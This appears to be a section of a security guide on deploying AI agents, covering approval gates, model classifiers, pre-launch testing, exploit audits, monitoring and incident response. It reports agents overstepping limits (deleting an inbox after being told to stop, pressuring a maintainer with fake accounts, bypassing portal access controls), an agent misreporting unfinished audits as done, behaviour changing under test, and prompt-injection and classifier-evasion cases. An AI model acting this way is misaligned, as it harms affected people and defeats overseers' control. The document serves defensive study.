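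A general assistant cannot work this way because its users make requests that nobody foresaw. Li and colleagues regard listing all its legitimate sequences of actions in advance as an unsolved problem. Separation also fails when a user asks the assistant to do whatever a client's email requests, because the steps then come from untrusted text. Such an assistant needs limits that do not depend on predicting the task, such as a sandbox, a short list of outbound destinations, narrow and short-lived credentials, backups it cannot reach, and separate sessions for the open web and for private files. When it has to pay a bill or change a customer's record, it can pass the request to a narrow agent with its own rules and caps, or wait for a person to approve it.

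## Approval of individual actions by people and by models

Once a security review has allowed an agent to run, an approval gate decides whether it may take a particular action. The gate has to be enforced outside the model, because an agent can fail to follow an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop, because nothing outside the model blocked the deletions.

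### How an approval gate works

Suppose the retailer's support agent wants to refund $260, which is above the $200 limit where a person has to decide.

1. The model outputs a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount.
2. The gate, which is ordinary software between the model and the payment system, holds the call.
3. The gate looks up the order and shows an employee the effect (a $260 refund), the resource (an order that cost $280) and the destination (the card that paid for it).
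4. The employee approves or refuses, and the gate records her decision.
5. If she approves, the gate releases that exact call once. A different amount, order or card needs a new approval.

Without the last step, an agent could get approval for one action and carry out another. For files, the gate should also check that the contents haven't changed since approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, applies the same principle when a user overrules its automatic reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the override allows only one retry of the exact action the reviewer refused.

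### What the person needs to see

OpenAI advises companies to show approvers the effect, resource and destination of an action, not just the name of a familiar service. An approver who sees only "Send email" can't tell whether the attachment is a receipt or the customer database. The agent's summary is a poor substitute for these details, because an agent that has misread its task or followed an injected instruction may also misdescribe the action. The gate should therefore build the approval screen from the tool call and the company's records.

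Sometimes even a complete description of the next action doesn't give an approver enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

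Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
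| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The groups were so small that the further gain from rearranging that information could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they may have been more alert than usual because unsafe requests were so common.

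Coding agents have a similar problem, because a short command can run a long program. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a routine command to clear old build files and rebuild a project. It deletes only files the computer can regenerate when run in one folder, but the identical command deletes the source code and its history in another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. Users had let actions through automatically in 80 reports, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on files.

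### Approval fatigue

People who see many harmless prompts tend to stop reading them. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a figure of 97%. A high acceptance rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

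Fatigue explains only part of this result, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk, and developers may take more care with their own code. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check. Still, many users have already stopped relying on prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

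In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%, according to Learn Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic told NIST that oversight had shifted from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, and had not decreased. The Greek Courier's 2026 repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, notes that part of the change may come from users adjusting a default that required manual approval.

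A person can stop an agent's action only if they are watching and it is slow enough to interrupt. The PocketOS deletion, for example, took nine seconds. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that complex tasks on Anthropic's public API also had less human oversight, with some form of it covering 67% of tool calls, compared with 87% for simple tasks.

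### What reviewing every action costs

If an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and a person spends ten seconds on each request, the reviews take 50 minutes. If it asks only about five consequential actions, the person can spend two minutes on each, twelve times as long, and finish in ten minutes.

Ten seconds is also too short for a proper check. Volunteers who used the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 33 seconds per decision, and 300 decisions at that speed would take two and three-quarter hours. An employee who supervises ten such agents would need more than eight hours to spend ten seconds on every decision, but only 100 minutes to check the consequential actions.

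The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. The other 295 go ahead without human approval, so enforced limits have to contain the damage from any wrongly classed as routine.

### Ways to ask less often

Asking for approval only before actions that are hard to undo reduces the number of prompts. In Learn Anthropic's summary, 0.8% of the actions studied were irreversible, which would be two or three of the 300. Developers can train the model to pause before such actions, and they can also mark a tool as destructive. Anthropic concedes in its filing that both methods have limits, because the seriousness of an action often depends on facts the model cannot see. For example, deleting a storage volume is routine in a test system but disastrous in production. A list of irreversible actions also leaves out some costly ones, such as a large payment that the bank can reverse.

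The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. Using several copies of one model as the approving agents would add little protection.

A person can also approve a plan before work begins. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent can read files and ask questions but cannot change anything until the user accepts its plan. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of prompts to approve individual actions. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though many rejections probably concern the design of the software rather than its safety. Anthropic notes that the method depends on plans being short enough to read. Users approving a plan also cannot foresee an instruction hidden in a document that the agent opens an hour later, so something still has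 to check that the agent's actions stay within the plan.

Agents can ask for clarification themselves. Claude did so on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest tasks. These questions direct a person's attention to work where the model is unsure, but they don't help when the model is confident and wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always stop at the right moments.

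Users can also set standing rules in advance. Yan tested this in a preregistered experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

| How the assistant got permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
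|---|---|---|---|
| A person approved every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules: allow, ask or never | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst because people set most of them (114 of 140) to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. In the second group, the model had referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, so a person had approved every one that went through.

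Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it. An employee who approves an agent's action at work may likewise be adding to its authority without noticing. The approval screen should show what the agent's task allows alongside the action it proposes.

### Letting a model approve routine actions

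A second model can review actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, allows file reads and edits within a project without review. It sends shell commands, web requests and most other actions to a classifier, which allows or blocks each one.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This prevents the agent from arguing for approval and keeps text injected into tool results from reaching the classifier. However, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. OpenAI's Auto-review model for Codex does receive tool results and the agent's visible updates, which provide more context but also more text that could mislead it.

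When either system blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason so that the agent can try something safer. OpenAI says Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. An agent could also use the retries to look for a way around the block, so Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The table gives published error rates. The Codex miss rate comes from Claw Times, a secondary source, and the share of refusals from OpenAI.

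| Approver and date | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request, and 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | No separate figure |
| Codex, spring 2026 | Synthetic actions that exceeded the user's request | 9.7% | Unknown, but it refuses only about 1% of all actions it reviews |
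| Claude Code, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | No figure |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | 7%, down from 12% before Anthropic's changes | No figure |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an overeager agent, but it is based on only about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as consent. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

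Anthropic also accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms. A fast first check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding a slower second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A company that gives an agent access to its production systems might reasonably prefer the stricter setting, which uses the first check alone.

In the test with 1,053 commands, the model blocked 937 and the people blocked 143. The people blocked only six that the model missed, so requiring a person's approval as well as the model's would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

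Auto mode did less well in an academic comparison. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When they replaced its classifier with their own system, Caper, and kept the rest of Claude Code the same, the figure fell to 6.9%. The difference was smaller on a broader benchmark, at 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. They used a GPT-5.6 model as auto mode's classifier, so Anthropic's own classifier may do better.

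Caper runs each command in a sandbox with the network switched off, then gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. The standalone version blocked 1.0% of matching tasks with harmless tools, compared with 61.8% when the same model had to predict the effects instead of observing them. The approach suits file changes but not emails to customers, which can't be recalled once sent. Wu and colleagues did not test tools that act harmlessly inside the sandbox but cause harm outside it.

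### OpenAI's warning and Anthropic's case for autonomy

OpenAI warns against relying on advisory checks alone. It counts a reviewing model as an advisory check, so the warning applies to auto mode and Auto-review. Anthropic objects to having people approve every step and wants them to set the direction, review the results and intervene when necessary. It expects consent fatigue to get worse as people supervise several fast agents at once.

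Each company accepts much of the other's argument. OpenAI agrees that obstructive controls can backfire, and it sells a model approver itself. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox and uses Auto-review to decide on requests to go beyond it, which reduces stops for human approval by a factor of about 200. If Auto-review wrongly lets an action out of the sandbox, only limits in the target system remain to restrict it.

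Anthropic calls approval of individual actions an important backstop and says that security designs that depend on perfect model behaviour will eventually fail. By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A company whose security review assumed that a developer approves each command now has to check which mode its sessions start in.

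The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many actions need a person's approval, which depends on what happens when the approver is wrong. The retailer can let a model approve refunds below $200 because the payment system's $1,000 daily cap limits the loss from its mistakes. No similar cap is possible for changes of login address, so a model's approval should not be enough for them.

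## Testing before launch and review after each change

The retailer's approval depends on limits such as the refund cap and the blocked login field, so someone has to check that they work before launch. Published hijacking rates cannot replace this check because they come from tests of models with other tools and permissions. OpenAI advises checking the affected system after each test to confirm that the control limited the outcome there. The tester should therefore look in the payment system for refunds that should have been blocked, rather than rely on the agent's report of its actions.

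### Testing the agent as deployed

Testers need a copy of the agent's full setup, with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live agent but with invented customers. The payment system runs in its test mode, the mail server holds every outgoing message, and the credentials work only inside the copy. A stand-in for the payment system that accepts every request cannot show whether the real one would refuse a bad refund. Likewise, connecting the agent through an administrator's account does not show what it could do with the account it will actually use.

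Nothing in the copy should be able to reach real people. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, the model's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A helpdesk test carries smaller risks, but it could still email a real customer.

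The table adapts the kinds of failure that OpenAI recommends testing to the retailer's support agent.

| Test | What the tester does | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Sends genuine-looking tickets of every common kind | The agent resolves them, and the limits rarely get in its way |
| Malicious content | Hides harmful instructions in otherwise useful tickets, attachments and delivery notes | No forbidden refund, edit or email takes effect |
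| Mistaken agent | Sends forbidden tool calls directly, using the agent's credential | The payment, records and mail systems refuse each one |
| Combined tools | Has the agent read private data with one tool, then use every tool whose output others can see | The data stays inside the permitted destinations |
| Memory | Plants a false rule in one ticket, then opens a ticket from another customer | The rule has no effect on the second customer |
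| Repetition | Makes a tool return errors after it has already acted | The caps hold and the agent stops |
| Stopping | Asks the employee on duty to halt the agent in the middle of a job | No new effects appear after the time the review assumed |

The mistaken-agent test bypasses the model. Getting a good model to attempt a $5,000 refund might take hundreds of tries, but a tester can send that request directly to the payment system in a minute. The tester should also try amounts just above and below each limit, and run several copies of the agent at once to see whether they share one cap.

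When testing with malicious content, the tester should record the actions the agent attempts as well as those it completes. If the agent requests a forbidden refund and the payment system refuses it, the payment control has worked even though the model failed to resist the content. The reviewer can accept that result for refunds, but the same failure would be alarming for an action that only the model's judgement prevents.

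An agent's operating conditions can also change its test results. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend repeating evaluations with different tools and levels of autonomy, and with and without other agents present. An agent that will share a case file with other agents should therefore also be tested with that file in place.

### Two automated audits

These tests check limits the reviewer already knows about. Weaknesses in the agent's software are harder to find by hand, because an outsider's text may pass through a dozen components before it reaches a command. Two research systems from autumn 2026 use AI models to search for such paths, then attack a running copy of the agent to see which ones can be exploited.

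*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides security testing between two agents. An analyser reads the target's source code and traces values that an outsider controls to sensitive operations, such as running a command or changing a file. For each possible path, it records the entry point, the operation, the supporting lines of code and the conditions that must hold. An exploiter then attacks an isolated copy of the target through the channels a real attacker would have, and revises each failed attempt based on how the copy responded. A separate program, rather than the exploiter, checks whether the harm occurred.

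*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first maps the agent's components and the connections between them. It marks each component with suspected weaknesses, taken from public reports about similar software and from its own scan of the code, and adds the agent's existing defences. It then finds routes across the map from an outside input to a dangerous operation. For each route, a model writes a realistic conversation of up to five turns that carries the test attack to the right point. The researchers reviewed the findings by hand.

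| | AgentXploit (September 2026) | AgentLens (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor supplies | Source code, configuration and an isolated running copy | The same, with the agent's prompts, permission settings and defences |
| Tested on | 72 known flaws in 12 open-source projects | Five open-source coding agents, and 20 known flaws in OpenClaw |
| Weaknesses confirmed | 59.3% of the known flaws, on average over three runs | 44 in the coding agents, and 15 of the 20 in OpenClaw |
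| False alarms | Two of five suspected paths in the one project checked by hand, before any attack on a running copy | None in OpenClaw |
| Average cost | 108,000 tokens and about eight minutes for each flaw | About 40 minutes for each agent |

The 44 weaknesses came from 70 candidate routes; testing did not confirm the rest. Twelve of the 44 now have entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. One of the twelve, in the coding agent Aider, shows a limit of human approval. Aider asks the user before it fetches a web address but does not check whether the address belongs to an internal system, so a user who approves a routine request can expose an internal system. Restricting network destinations would block such a request even if the user approved it.

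Finding a path was harder for AgentXploit than exploiting one. When Liang and colleagues told the exploiter what the flaw was, it succeeded 88.0% of the time. In their first full run, 20 of the 29 failures happened because the analyser never found the path. Success rates also differed between projects, which the average doesn't show. One project supplied 22 of the 72 flaws, and the success rate on the other 50 in that run was 48%.

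A general coding agent is a weaker auditor than a specialized system such as AgentXploit or AgentLens. OpenAI's Codex, running the same model as AgentXploit, confirmed 38.4% of the flaws, and 46.3% with a comparable budget. In 92 of its 216 standard runs, it reported that it was finished but had not demonstrated the flaw, usually with budget left. Claude Opus 4.6 found at most two of the 20 OpenClaw flaws on its own, and 15 when run inside AgentLens. A reviewer who asks a coding agent to "check this for security problems" should not treat a short, confident report as an audit.

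Ordinary monitoring may also miss a successful attack. Liang and colleagues examined seven attacks that worked and found that three set off none of the ten standard web-firewall rules they tried. The few routine requests they sent to each target worked as well after the attack as before, so a test that only checks whether the service still runs would have missed all seven attacks.

Both audits are cheap enough to repeat with each software release, but neither can show that an agent is safe. AgentLens missed a quarter of the known OpenClaw flaws, and nobody knows how many it missed in the five coding agents. Its underlying model's training data may also have included the public flaws, although that did not help the model much when it was used alone. Lv and colleagues tested mostly coding agents, so the results may not apply to helpdesk agents.

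Both methods need the source code. If the retailer rents its agent, only the supplier can use them, and the retailer has to ask for the results. A code audit doesn't examine the retailer's own decisions. It could reveal that an attacker can run commands on the server, but not that the agent refunds every customer who complains.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1−p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

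(1−p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The 3 is used because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

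The retailer's email trial covers one ticket in 20 for 30 days. If the helpdesk receives 200 tickets a day, the trial produces 300 emails. Even if all 300 are correct, the agent's underlying failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean two bad emails a day once the agent answers every ticket. The 1% figure holds only if reviewers can recognise a bad email, so they need to know the correct answers.

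Testing attacks with new wording, channels and goals adds more evidence than repeating the same ones. For example, a tester might write ten malicious tickets and run each 30 times. If each ticket either always fools the agent or never does, the 300 runs provide no more evidence than ten. If none of the tickets fools the agent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 26%.

If one of the 300 trials fails, the team cannot fix the fault and report the other 299 as clean. One failure in 300 puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 1.6%. The repaired agent needs a new series of trials because the earlier ones tested the version before the fix.

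The calculation applies to behaviour that varies from run to run, mainly the model's choices. A payment system that compares an amount with a fixed limit should give the same answer every time, so a few well-chosen trials can show whether the limit works. The retailer would need about 300,000 trials without a forbidden refund to show by testing alone that a model issues one less than once in 100,000 tickets. This is another reason to put the important limits outside the model.

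A finished test also doesn't account for how attackers adapt. When AgentXploit's exploiter attacked a GPT-4.1 agent on the AgentDojo benchmark, its success rate rose from 48.0% at the start to 79.2% after 50 rounds of revision. A tester who tried each attack only once would have badly underestimated the danger.

Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task fell from 34% to 7% when one added line told it that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling the models they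 were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured, whether correctly or not, changed the results a great deal.

A tester can reduce this problem by making the copy look like an ordinary working day, with realistic names and routine tickets among the malicious ones. The mistaken-agent test avoids the problem completely because the payment system's response does not depend on what a model believes.

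### Changes that send an agent back to review

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, so the retailer's approval record lists the changes that end approval for the part of the agent's work they affect.

| Change | Example at the retailer | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier moves the agent to a newer version | Everything that depends on the model's choices |
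| New tool | The agent can look up stock in the warehouse | The new tool with each existing one |
| New write permission | A telephone number field becomes editable | Forbidden edits, and restoring the old values |
| New data source | The agent starts reading product reviews | Malicious content placed in reviews |
| Memory | The agent keeps notes on customers between tickets | Whether one customer's ticket affects another's |
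| More autonomy | Refunds up to $400 no longer wait for an employee | The caps and the maximum completed effect |
| New destination | The agent can email suppliers as well as customers | Whether customers' data can reach suppliers |

Some of these changes look harmless. For example, letting an agent read product reviews gives it no new power, but it lets anyone who can post a review put text in front of the agent. Switching to a better model may make the agent resist more attacks, but the new model may still find a way round a restriction that the previous model couldn't get past.

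New instructions should also count as a change, since they made a great difference in Litvak's phishing test. Correcting a spelling mistake does not need a full review, but someone other than the author should decide whether an edit is minor. The team can rerun the existing tests automatically in either case.

The reviewer should compare each new configuration with the last one that passed a full review, because a series of small permissions can add up to a large one. The approved configuration also remains useful as a fallback when a new model or tool is introduced. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can return to known good behaviour. The retailer can return to an earlier model only if its supplier still offers it.

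### When a connector gains a write action

Some changes happen without the organisation deciding on them. OpenAI warns that a connector, the software that links an agent to an outside service, can start as read-only and gain a write action in an update. For example, the retailer might have a simple agent that tells customers where their parcels are, using a connector run by the delivery company. An update to that connector could add a write action.

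1. At the start of each session, the harness asks the connector for a list of its tools.
2. The connector returns a name, a description and the required inputs for each tool, and the harness adds them to the model's input.
3. One night, the delivery company adds a tool that redirects a parcel to a new address.
4. The next morning the harness fetches the longer list, and the model can choose the new tool.
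5. The retailer's credential has the delivery company's default permissions, which include redirecting parcels, so the call succeeds.

A customer can now ask the retailer's agent to redirect someone else's parcel. No one at the retailer has changed any code, and the security register still describes the agent as read-only.

To detect this, the retailer saves the tool list that the reviewer approved, including every description and input. Before each session, a program outside the model compares the current list with the saved one. It can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that change if any character changes, and then show the reviewer the difference:

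```
approved on 3 November           offered on 1 December

find_parcel(order)               find_parcel(order)
delivery_times(postcode)         delivery_times(postcode, notify=yes)   CHANGED
                                 redirect_parcel(order, address)        NEW
```

The changed line is easy to overlook. The tool still looks up delivery times, but it now has a setting, on by default, that may send someone a message. The program should hide new and changed tools from the agent until their owner has reviewed them, and let the unchanged tool keep working.

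If the connector runs on the retailer's own machines, the retailer can also pin the version, so that no update installs automatically. The six agencies recommend a list of approved tools and their approved versions. Pinning also stops security fixes from installing automatically, so the retailer has to test and install them promptly itself.

Neither method detects when a remote tool's behaviour changes but its description doesn't. A read-only credential gives better protection, because the delivery company's system would refuse a request to redirect a parcel, whatever the request is called. The retailer can also look up the parcel for a test order each day and confirm that the lookup changed nothing. This would catch an accidental change more reliably than a malicious one, since an attacker could leave test orders alone.

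### What to record for each action

Testing before launch covers only the situations people anticipated, so the retailer also has to monitor the live agent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, and to trigger automatic safeguards or human review.

The table shows a log entry for the $260 refund that an employee had to approve. It combines OpenAI's minimum list with advice from *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* by Goli (2026), an engineer at the bank Capital One.

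| What the log records | Entry for this refund |
|---|---|
| Who or what started the task | A ticket from the customer who placed the order |
| Which agent acted | The support agent, with its configuration number |
| What it had read | References to the ticket, the order and a photograph |
| What it tried to do, and to what | Refund $260 to the card that paid for the order |
| Which permissions and rules applied | The refund limits in force at that minute, with their version |
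| Who or what allowed it | The payment rules, then a named employee at 14:02 |
| What happened | The payment system's reference number and the amount it moved |

Goli points out that a policy of least privilege does not prove what access an agent had at the time of an incident. The log therefore has to record the permissions in force at that time, because the current settings may include a limit that someone added afterwards. If a malicious document caused the incident, a record of what the agent had read lets investigators find every other action that followed from that document.

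The log should also record refused actions. One refused refund may be an honest mistake, but a refusal followed by an attempt to get the same result through another tool should trigger an alert. OpenAI advises minimising the sensitive content in logs, since a second copy of every customer's letter could also be stolen. Logs can usually refer to the original records instead of copying them.

Many organisations also have a second AI model read the agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than expected. The second model may still catch things that fixed rules miss, but the payment system records a refund whether or not the agent explains its reasoning.

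Two incidents show how much detection speed varies. During AISI's cybersecurity tests, monitoring picked up unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got round access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened files that were not public. Goli reports that nobody notified the agency concerned, Services Australia, until 10 September, 84 days later.

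### Stopping, revoking and cancelling

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations. Goli adds a third, cancelling the actions the agent has already queued. If responders to an incident do only one of these, they leave something running.

| What responders do | What can continue |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent's process | Other services may still hold valid tokens, a scheduler may restart the agent, and queued emails go out |
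| Revoke its credentials | The process keeps running with the data it has already read, and some services accept old tokens until they expire |
| Cancel its queued actions | A running agent with valid credentials fills the queue again |

Suppose the support agent starts emailing customers the wrong refund policy. An employee stops the agent, but 60 messages are still queued on the mail server and a translation agent is working on 12 more. To end the incident, she also has to stop the translation agent, revoke the credential that sends mail, and empty the queue. She then checks the mail server's log to confirm that no more messages have gone out.

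Revoking all of the agent's access at once can cause further damage if other services depend on the same account. OpenAI recommends removing only as much authority as is needed to contain the problem, so the retailer could revoke the agent's permission to send email but let it keep drafting replies. This works only if the agent has separate credentials for separate jobs. If responders do not yet know what is wrong, they should cut off more access and restore it later.

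A program can respond faster than a person, for example by suspending the mail credential as soon as the agent exceeds its hourly limit. OpenAI advises restricting automatic responses to pre-approved containment steps and leaving serious or unclear incidents to human judgement. An agent that investigates another agent also needs narrow permissions, because it will read the same malicious content.

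### Rehearsing the response

A stop procedure that nobody has tried may depend on a password that only one person knows. OpenAI recommends response drills before an agent receives broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The retailer can run them in its test copy:

1. The tester starts a normal batch of tickets and, without warning the staff on duty, makes one tool return malicious instructions.
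2. The agent, or a script that plays its part, begins sending invented customer data to a test mailbox.
3. Staff have to notice the alert, stop the agent, revoke its credentials and cancel its queue, using only the written procedure.
4. The tester tries the old credentials again and looks for any effect after the time at which staff said they had finished.
5. Staff work out from the logs which customers they would have to contact, and restore the altered records.

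At least one drill should take place at night or on a weekend, when the head of the helpdesk is off duty. The most useful result is the time between the first and last bad actions. The retailer's reviewer assumed four hours, which allowed 160 emails. If the measured time is half an hour, the exposure falls to 20 emails. If it is two days, the reviewer has to reduce the limit or refuse the permission.

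For actions that finish too fast for anyone to stop, like the deletion at PocketOS, the drill should focus on recovery, including a full restore from the backup.

### Returning to review after an incident

OpenAI defines an agent incident as a failure or misuse that creates an unauthorised effect, or could plausibly create one. The definition includes near misses, which the retailer might otherwise ignore because no customer complained. An agent should return to review if any of the following happens:

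- It completes an action outside its approved purpose.
- Only luck, or the last remaining control, prevents such an action.
- A limit outside the model fails, even if nobody exploits the failure.
- Staff take longer to stop the agent than the review assumed.
- Investigators cannot establish from the logs what the agent did, or what led it to act.

The affected permission stays off until the review is complete, both in this agent and in any other with the same weakness. The reviewer has to find out which assumption in the original threat model was wrong. If the agent obeyed a malicious attachment but the payment system blocked the refund, the assumption that the payment system limits refunds may still hold. If the refund went through, improving the model's instructions is not enough, because the approval relied on a limit that did not work. The incident and several variations of it also become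 permanent tests that every later version has to pass.

OpenAI advises documenting the conditions for resuming operation for each deployment. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and publicly named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a reassessment of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that all three were in place and that most testing could resume. The retailer can write its own conditions before launch, when staff are not under pressure from a backlog of tickets to switch the agent back on.

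## How deployments get past review

Tests and drills help only if someone sends the agent to review. An agent can reach live systems without being reviewed, or keep running long after its approval no longer matches what it does. The table lists seven ways this happens. Most can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

| Route | How the agent avoids review | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
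| Staff connect an agent to their own accounts | It uses access the employee already has, so nobody files a request | An account that works all night, or an unfamiliar program among those staff have authorised |
| A supplier adds agent features to an approved product | Reviewers approved the product once, and updates install automatically | Logged actions that the product could not take when it was approved |
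| A pilot becomes production | Customers or staff come to depend on it before anyone decides its future | A "trial" that is past its end date or never had one |
| Permissions grow by small grants | Each request looks minor beside the one before | A wide gap between today's permissions and those at the last full review |
| A waiver never expires | Nobody has to renew it | A waiver with no end date, or one whose signatory has left |
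| Reviewers answer to the manager who owns the deadline | A refusal would delay their own manager's launch | Reviews that never end in refusal |
| Internal use or testing is exempt | The rules apply only from public release, but the agent already has working credentials | Agents on company systems that are missing from the register |

### Unregistered agents

An unregistered agent runs in an organisation without the security team's knowledge. The trade press calls it a "shadow agent", and Ward (2026), in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, describes such agents using employees' access to alter critical systems. The OpenID Foundation's unnamed investment firms and insurers, whose agents log in as human staff, are real examples. In those firms, a manager may well have known about the agent while the security team did not.

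In *Shadow Agents, Standing Privileges, and the Governance Gap Between Deployment and Discovery*, Badlani and Bansal (2026) draw attention to the time before anyone finds an agent that got past review. Standing privileges are access that stays on whether or not anyone needs it, so an agent that borrows them can use them throughout that time. A list of authorised programs will reveal an agent that connected through OAuth, but not one that logs in through a browser with an employee's password. To find the second kind, the security team has to look for behaviour unlike a person's.

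Surveys suggest that weak oversight of AI is common, but their figures are not specific to agents. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on research by Reco, which sells software for finding and controlling such tools. The research counts AI tools in general, many of which cannot take actions. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) also covers AI in general, and its figure is a share of organisations, so a hospital with one unapproved transcription tool could count the same as one with fifty unapproved agents.

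*Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa by Veeam, which sells backup and data protection software. In the survey, 70% admitted that automated AI workflows handle sensitive data "without full oversight". Few security managers would claim full oversight of anything, so that wording is likely to produce a high figure.

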